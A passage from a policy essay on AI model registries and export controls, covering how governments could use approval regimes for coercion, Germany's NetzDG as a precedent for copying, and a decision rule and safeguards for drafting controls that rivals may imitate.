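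Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Meanwhile, the administration keeps adding its own demands. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### How a registry could become a means of pressure

A registry gives a government leverage over companies that want access to its market, as a supply-chain review does, and the easiest way to use it is to delay approval. In June 2025, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the CAC was holding up AI features Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones because of the trade war with the United States. Apple needed a Chinese partner because companies that build public services on someone else's model in China must use one that has been filed. Nobody reported that Beijing had demanded anything in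 return for approval, but a regulator that delays without formally refusing does not have to explain whether it is checking a model or waiting for a tariff cut. AppInChina also warns that approval can be "challenging" for foreign-invested companies, although it has an interest in saying so because it sells them help.

An American approval law could work the same way against Chinese developers. The July FRONTIER bill covers any developer in interstate or foreign commerce whose model passes the threshold, wherever its headquarters are. American officials could block a hosted service fairly easily. They would have much less power over a company such as DeepSeek that posts its weights for anyone to download, because they could act only against the American companies that host or use the weights.

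Another danger is that governments could use testing rules to force disclosure. A test normally requires access to a running model, but a regulator could demand a copy of the weights, which would amount to handing over the product. Test results are valuable too. A report showing that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller helps the developer fix its safeguards, but an intelligence agency could also learn from it what to use the model for. According to Lawfare, the American order gives early access to the security establishment instead of the civilian office that had done most government testing. Foreign governments will reasonably suspect that American spies get a month's head start with each new model, whether or not they do.

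An American developer would face the same problem in China. OpenAI could hardly let a Chinese government laboratory examine an unreleased model without exposing its methods, and American export rules might forbid it anyway. If both countries insisted on deep access, each would in practice close its market to the other's best models, even if neither refused an application.

Officials can also attach political terms to approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and move on to speech. China's tests already cover both safety and speech. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". A developer could ignore that standard by giving up federal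 customers, but the same condition in a release licence would determine which models everyone else could use.

Content rules also make coercion hard to identify, because if a law defines criticism of a ruling party as a danger, removing that criticism counts as a safety measure. A model registry that covers only the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control gives officials less room to treat criticism this way.

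### What happened to Germany's online content law

No one has yet measured how model registries spread. The nearest comparison is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG). It required social networks with more than two million registered users to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. In February 2018, Human Rights Watch warned that the law set "a dangerous precedent" for other governments (reposted by Hiiraan Online, 2018).

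The Danish think tank Justitia then counted the law's imitators. In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) looked for laws and bills that made platforms liable for users' posts in broadly the same way as Germany's, and searched official documents for references to NetzDG. Justitia's first count, in May 2019, had found 13 countries and the European Union. It later added Egypt, and in 2020 it found 11 more, for a total of 25.

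Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights, rated only one of the 11 new countries, Austria, as "free". Several of the new laws went well beyond the German one. Morocco's draft covered false information and threats to the kingdom's "sacredness", and Cambodia's covered incitement to "anarchy". Pakistan's rules gave platforms 24 hours to remove posts that the government found objectionable, or six hours in an emergency.

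The study supports a weaker claim than *The Digital Berlin Wall*, the Future of Free Speech project's own announcement, which describes the 25 countries as "copy-pasting" NetzDG. Of the 11 new countries, only Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey referred to the German law in their bills, laws or official statements. Justitia counted Nigeria and Cambodia as indirect cases because they had studied Singapore's law, which cited Germany's. Justitia linked the other five to the German law only by the subject and content of their rules.

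Cambodia had started work on its law in 2010, seven years before NetzDG. The sponsor of Nigeria's bill, accused of plagiarising Singapore, replied that countries with similar problems write similar laws. He had an interest in saying so, but research on diffusion uses the same explanation as its null hypothesis. The 24-hour deadline is weak evidence of copying, because technology companies had already accepted it in a voluntary European code in 2016. Governments are also more likely to choose 24 hours independently than a computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

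An explicit citation is better evidence of copying, but it mostly shows how a government justified its law. Kyrgyzstan's government cited Germany, France and Britain in support of a bill on "manipulation of information". Its officials may have learned from the three countries, or they may have already wanted a censorship bill and cited those countries to make it look respectable. To tell which, a researcher would need drafts from before and after the officials read the German law, or a comparison with similar countries that considered such rules and rejected them. Justitia had neither, and it concedes that blaming Germany for authoritarian laws would be misleading.

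NetzDG probably made some of these laws easier to write and defend, and it may have determined their form, but there is little evidence that it made governments want to censor. Some of the copies failed. France's constitutional court struck down much of that country's law, Malaysia repealed its own, and the Kyrgyz president sent the bill back to parliament for review.

An American approval law would similarly help other governments justify their own, especially those that want to decide what a chatbot may tell their citizens. If Congress passes one, there is perhaps a 60% chance that at least two other governments will cite it within two years to support their own approval rules. China has less to gain from the precedent because it already has a registry. There is about an even chance that it will add compulsory tests for hacking and biological weapons in that time, but it has its own reasons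 to do so, since its draft export catalogue already treats AI-generated malicious code as a danger.

### Which designs carry the least leverage

How much pressure officials can apply depends largely on what happens if they do nothing.

| Design | Example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | California's SB 53 | The developer can release the model |
| Compulsory test with a deadline and no veto | Blueprint assessed by the Institute for Security and Technology | The developer can release it after the deadline |
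| Emergency order that expires | FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer can release it |
| Government test before deployment | SAFE AI Act | The model waits for its test |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | The model stays unreleased |
| Review on unpublished criteria | Current American framework | The developer must guess whether it is safe to proceed |

California's law gives officials the least to withhold, because developers don't need a permit to release a model. The state can punish a large developer that fails to publish the safety framework described in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* But the lack of a permit requirement also means the state cannot stop a model whose framework is bad.

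The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a middle course. Developers would have to submit a model for testing, but the evaluator could not block its release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could proceed, so officials could delay a release only for a fixed period. The institute notes that testing would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Developers would also have to be liable for severe harm. The blueprint states this as a principle without working out a standard, and liability would do little good if the harm were a pandemic.

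For that reason, a deadline probably needs to be backed by an emergency power. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a realistic prospect of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer had complied or the risk had passed. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing, after which the developer could appeal to the courts.

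These terms tie the restriction to the danger much more closely than Lutnick's June bargain with Anthropic did. Some abuse would still be possible, because 45 days is a long time for a new model and a secretary could keep making new findings. The bill would also largely provide the "fair and clearly defined procedure" that ARI wants before the government restricts any deployment.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Without this clause, the Commerce Department could bypass even a careful registry law by sending another export directive. The department could still send one under the clause if it cited a different ground, such as foreign military use.

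## Designing a control in the expectation that it will be copied

An emergency order with fixed terms is a better model for a foreign government to copy than a letter based on unpublished criteria. But a drafter who expects a rival to copy a control should first ask whether to adopt it at all.

### A decision rule

The drafter can weigh the security gain against the extra harm that the example is likely to cause:

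net value = V − (p1 − p0) × H

V is the security gain from the control, and H is the harm if the rival uses its own version coercively. The chance that the rival builds a version after seeing the control is p1, and the chance that it would have built one anyway is p0. Only the added chance, p1 − p0, counts against the control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 10, H is 40 and p1 is 0.9. If p0 is 0.3, the example adds 0.6 × 40 = 24 units of expected harm, and the net value is −14. If p0 is 0.8, the example adds only 4 units, and the net value is +6. The control breaks even when p0 is 0.65.

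A rival may also build a tool and never use it. If the chance of coercive use is one half, the drafter should halve H, which changes the −14 to −2. If several states might copy the control, the drafter should add up the harm from each.

The Chinese record suggests a high p0 for a general export control law or a review of network equipment, and a low p0 for a 50% rule. A drafter who accepts this evidence might adopt a network review and reject a 50% rule, even if both offered the same security gain. The calculation is most useful before anyone publishes a proposal, because the example remains even if the government later repeals the control. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over chip tracking while the measure was still only a bill in Congress.

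To estimate H, the drafter should look at what the rival could withhold, which may be unrelated to the goods in the original control. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) gives three signs of a true chokepoint: one country or bloc has close to 90% of the market, buyers cannot find substitutes quickly, and a cutoff hurts the target far more than the supplier. Medical masks lacked the second sign. The United States imported about three-quarters of them from China in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year.

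Rare earths pass all three tests. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. The estimate seems high for a single metal, but even a tenth of that loss would be many times what China would lose in sales.

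### Limits that a legislature can write

Safeguards restrain the government that adopts them, and they reduce H if the rival copies them too. Each safeguard weakens at least one of the features that let officials repurpose a control.

| Safeguard | Feature it weakens | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow statutory purpose | Vague "national security" | New dangers need a new law | Moderate |
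| Published criteria | Case-by-case licensing | Companies design products just inside the limits | Mixed |
| Time limits | Suspension at will | A useful control may lapse | Mixed |
| Route off the list | Case-by-case licensing | Officials must reveal some evidence | Mixed |
| Independent review | Weak courts | Delay, and risk to secret sources | Good, if someone can sue |
| Minimal data collection | Commercial data from applicants | Evasion is harder to spot | Good for nuclear weapons, untested for chips |
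| Decisions shared among states | Suspension at will | Slow decisions and vetoes | Moderate |
| Guaranteed access for allies | Suspension at will | Less leverage, more routes for smugglers | Weak |
| Ban on trading the control | Suspension at will | Fewer things to offer in a crisis | Weak so far |

Officials rarely narrow their own powers. Fishman notes that Americans in both parties have warned against overusing sanctions since 2016, yet every president this century has imposed them at about twice the rate of the one before. He therefore wants Congress to exempt more sectors from sanctions imposed without its approval, as existing law partly does for food, medicine and informational materials, and to limit sanctions on treaty allies.

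A narrowly worded law can restrain officials if a court enforces it, but it restrains them little if they can use a broader law instead. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the American emergency powers act does not authorise tariffs, but the president could still impose them under Section 232, the national security provision on imports.

For AI hardware, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends controlling only risks so large that no one could pay for the damage afterwards, and leaving consumer chips alone. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a law limited to them could leave nearly all chips unregulated.

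American law already contains some of the procedural safeguards in the table. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* requires transparency about the reasons for refusing a license, and it records Congress's view that officials should generally decide within 30 days. Companies in the CSIS survey often waited six months or more, and 58% said they had lost customers to foreign competitors because of delays. The 30-day target fails because there is no consequence for missing it. Automatic approval after the deadline would give officials a reason to decide on time.

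Published technical limits also go out of date. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* recommends regular updates and a standing group of technical advisers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a review at least once a year and cites as a precedent the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which must by law review its list at least every two years. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, has also proposed mandatory evaluations of novel controls such as the foreign direct product rules.

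Reviews accomplish little if nobody has defined failure beforehand. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) studies 20 cases of American economic pressure and recommends that officials set conditions for failure in advance, along with limits on what they will do. Each campaign would then be reviewed annually against those conditions, and measures would be removed where warranted. Kilcrease accepts coercion as a legitimate aim, but the same approach would suit a safety control.

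An expiry date goes further than a review because officials have to justify keeping a control that would otherwise lapse. The main American export control statute has no expiry date, though one provision on direct products that BIS administers ends after seven years and requires officials to explain any waivers to Congress. An expiry date has a different effect when it applies to the suspension of a control. Under the US-China truce, the suspended controls return unless the two governments keep talking, so every deadline creates a new occasion for bargaining.

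The truce also shows a poor route off a list. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China extended its suspension of control-list measures against those entities to carry out the results of trade talks, as it did for firms on the Unreliable Entity List. A listed company cannot tell from that what it could do to be removed. The American statute has a related gap. It mentions criteria for adding products to the control list and for removing them, but for people and companies it mentions only criteria for adding them. BIS's regulations do supply a removal procedure, but BIS could change it without asking Congress.

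### Checks from outside the agency

Courts can check an agency only if someone has the right to sue and a reason to. Exporters often have no reason to sue, because they need the agency's goodwill for their next licence. A law can extend the right to sue to customers and competitors. It can also let judges see secret evidence in private, although this slows decisions and some intelligence agencies will still prefer to drop a case. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests adding inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports, which work without a lawsuit.

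An agency cannot use data it never collected to choose whom to cut off. The same paper would limit identity checks to direct buyers of very large amounts of cloud computing. An agency that sees only large buyers, however, will miss a smuggler who uses 50 small ones. A more ambitious design would tell the regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where "information barriers" confirm enough about a warhead to verify an agreement without revealing its design. Nobody has shown that the equivalent for AI chips would be secure.

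Sharing decisions with other states makes it harder for one leader to trade a control away, but sharing only a list does much less. *Hard Then, Harder Now* explains that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a common list but decide individually whether to approve each sale. CoCom went further, but its members still didn't always comply. In 1987 American analysts discovered that the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian firm had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Frustrated by weak enforcement, Washington imposed controls on its own allies.

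CSIS prefers smaller coalitions, which can act faster than Wassenaar, and cites the controls that a group without Russia adopted in 2024. Such a coalition would probably restrain its members from bargaining alone, but it could coerce a rival as easily as a single state could. It would therefore do more to protect allies than to reassure Beijing.

Allies also want assurances about their own supply. Woodward and Rogoyski propose published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier breaks its word. They also concede, with Europe's Galileo satellites in mind, that such assurances "are never fully credible". Assurances protect an ally better when they do not depend on the supplier keeping its word. A government that holds a model's weights on its own computers can keep running the model after a cutoff, whereas one with only a written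 assurance loses access and can only protest. However, the supplier gives up control of the weights, and a thief could then steal them from the ally.

### Banning the sale of relief

The export control act's ban on fees is the closest example of a tested ban on trading away a control, and it has not worked well. The act forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, so the Trump administration collected its 25% charge on Nvidia's H200 chips as an import tariff.

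The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the arguments for and against the tariff's legality. One argument against it is that the phrase "in connection with" arguably covers charges under other laws too. Another is that the tariff may fall almost entirely on exports, because it exempts chips for American data centres, consumers, research and public agencies. In its favour, some chips for domestic use might still be subject to the tariff, and a company could avoid it by making the chips in America. Lawfare has published an argument that the scheme is plainly illegal.

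No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, and one may never do so, because if Nvidia sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked for its records, not for an end to the arrangement.

A stronger ban would cover payments, tariffs, investments and trade concessions under any law, and let competitors sue. It would still miss bargains that involve no money, such as Washington's decision to hold back more than 100 listings. To cover those, the law would have to require officials to give a written reason whenever they suspend or withhold a control, and allow only reasons related to the danger.

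This would leave a government with less to bargain with in a crisis. In June 2025 Washington got rare-earth licences partly by lifting its controls on chip-design software. Under a strict ban it would have had to offer something else, such as lower tariffs. But mixing the two purposes also causes problems, because they can require opposite policies. To deter an attack on Taiwan, Fishman argues, Washington should let China depend on American technology and keep the threat of a cutoff in reserve. To weaken China's forces before any attack, it should cut supplies now. A government that wants to coerce would do better to pass a separate law for that purpose than to use its safety controls. Otherwise its security principles will look "negotiable for the right fee", as Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the 2025 revenue-sharing arrangement, according to Export Compliance Daily.

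### Would a rival keep the safeguards?

A rival can copy a control's powers without its safeguards, and past cases suggest that it often will. China copied the American content threshold but lowered it from 25% to 0.1% and left out the detailed guidance on prices. Several countries that imitated Germany's online content law went much further than Germany had.

Even so, safeguards can be worth having if there is only a modest chance that the rival keeps them. Suppose they reduce V from 10 to 8, and reduce the harm from a copy that keeps them from 40 to 15. With one chance in four that the rival keeps them, the expected harm from its version is 33.75. The decision rule then needs separate harms for the version that follows the example (H1) and the one the rival would have built anyway (H0):

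net value = V − (p1 × H1 − p0 × H0)

If p0 is 0.3, the safeguards improve the result from −14 to about −10.4, but the control is still a mistake. If p0 is 0.8, they improve it from +6 to about +9.6. Under these assumptions, the safeguards improve the result if the chance that the rival keeps them is above 9%. If there is no chance of that, they lower the result by 2 units and bring no benefit abroad.

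Drafters can improve those odds by choosing safeguards that do not depend on judges. A right of appeal means little where the ruling party controls the courts, but a numerical limit written into the text or an expiry date would work in almost any legal system. A rival could still remove either, but only publicly, which would give other governments something specific to object to.

Another objection is that restraint gains nothing if the rival would act anyway. In that case p1 and p0 are nearly equal, and the decision rule favors adopting a useful control. Some evidence supports this view. ThePrint, an Indian news site, lists measures that China prepared during the truce, including the two supply-chain and anti-sanctions decrees of April 2026. That month Chinese officials also held early talks with makers of solar manufacturing equipment about limiting exports of their best technology to the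 United States. These steps are good evidence that a pause does not stop Beijing, but weaker evidence about p0, because the American examples already existed.

A high p0 is also a reason to word a control more carefully. China would probably have passed a general export control law without an American one, but it took much of its language from American rules. Restraint also has benefits that do not depend on the rival. CSIS warns that allies hesitate to join controls that Washington may later trade away, since their companies would then have lost sales for nothing.

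### Mutual limits

CSIS proposes that Washington and Beijing discuss guardrails for export controls in general, covering standards for adding products, listing and delisting companies, checks on end users, and extraterritorial reach. The two governments have so far agreed only on pauses. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that they released no joint text of their October 2025 deal, so each relies on its own account. Both sides extended the pauses in November 2026. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, at a time when China was extending its own measures two months at a time.

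Extraterritorial reach is probably the best place to start, because each government dislikes the other's rules and has barely used its own newest ones. They could agree to apply no rule to foreign-made goods below a set share of content, and to give six months' notice of any new rule. Anyone could check compliance by reading the published rules. A promise not to slow licences would be much harder to verify, because a slowdown appears in customs figures only months later, and its cause does not appear there at all.

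The two governments may not need a treaty for this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes how their leaders once announced a restraint on the role of AI that each side already favoured for its own reasons. The two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. There is perhaps a one in four chance of a similar statement on foreign-made goods within two years, and perhaps a one in ten chance of an agreement on all four of CSIS's topics.

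### Reading a clause as its target

Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* describes the United States as discovering what it is like when others do to it what it has done to them. A drafter can find this out earlier with a receiving-end test: put the rival's ministry in place of the home agency, pick a domestic company that the law would cover, and ask what a hostile official could lawfully do to it. Here is an invented compute-licensing clause of a common type:

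> No one may buy, run or rent computing capacity above a level that the Secretary sets, except under a licence. The Secretary may grant, refuse, suspend or revoke a licence in the interests of national security or foreign policy, and may require any relevant information. This section applies anywhere in the world to capacity that contains domestic parts or technology.

Now suppose that China passes the same clause, with its commerce minister in the Secretary's role, and uses it against an American cloud company whose data centre in Malaysia has backup batteries from China.

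| Wording | What the official could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "a level that the Secretary sets" | Lower the level until it covers the company | Put the number in the law |
| "national security or foreign policy" | Refuse because of American tariffs | List the dangers |
| "grant, refuse, suspend or revoke" | Leave the application unanswered, or close the site during a dispute | Set a deadline and require evidence |
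| "any relevant information" | Demand the names of all customers, including American agencies | List the permitted questions |
| "domestic parts or technology" | Claim authority over the site because of its batteries | Count only the AI chips |

A redraft might read:

1. An operator needs a licence to run a cluster that can perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Linked sites count as one. Each year the regulator publishes a technical review of this number, which only the legislature may change.
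2. Outside this country, the law applies only to clusters whose AI chips a domestic company designed.
3. The regulator may refuse or revoke a licence only on evidence that the operator cannot protect its models from theft, or that the cluster is likely to help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack essential infrastructure.
4. If the regulator does not decide within 60 days, the operator may proceed.
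5. The regulator may ask who owns the cluster, where it is, how large it is and who rents more than a tenth of it, and may use the answers only to enforce this law.
6. A refusal must state how the operator can remove the danger. Once the operator has done so, the regulator must grant the licence. The operator may appeal to an independent court.
7. No official may grant, refuse, delay or suspend a licence in return for a payment, investment or trade concession, under this or any other law. Customers and competitors may sue to enforce this.
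8. Operators in partner countries get six months' notice before they lose a licence, except in an emergency order of up to 30 days.
9. This law ends after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The number in the first article comes from the American executive order of 2023 and equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 chips the working unit of frontier computing in 2026 and estimate that it costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, no hospital or university would need a licence. The redraft leaves out shared decisions, which a national law cannot create on its own.

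These changes weaken the control. An understaffed regulator could miss the deadline and let a dangerous cluster go ahead, and showing evidence to an operator could expose an informant. If better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous, the legislature will be slow to change the size threshold. The second article involves a harder choice. It keeps American authority over Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, but the drafter must then accept Chinese authority over a Gulf data centre that runs on Huawei's chips.

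The drafter should run the test a second time with the goods that the rival controls, since China answered American chip rules with controls on rare earths. If the original clause covered magnets instead of computing capacity, Beijing could hold up any factory in the world that uses Chinese magnets, for any reason or none. Under the redraft, only the largest buyers would need a licence. A German carmaker would get its magnets within 60 days unless the ministry had evidence that the magnets were likely to end up in the listed weapons or attacks.
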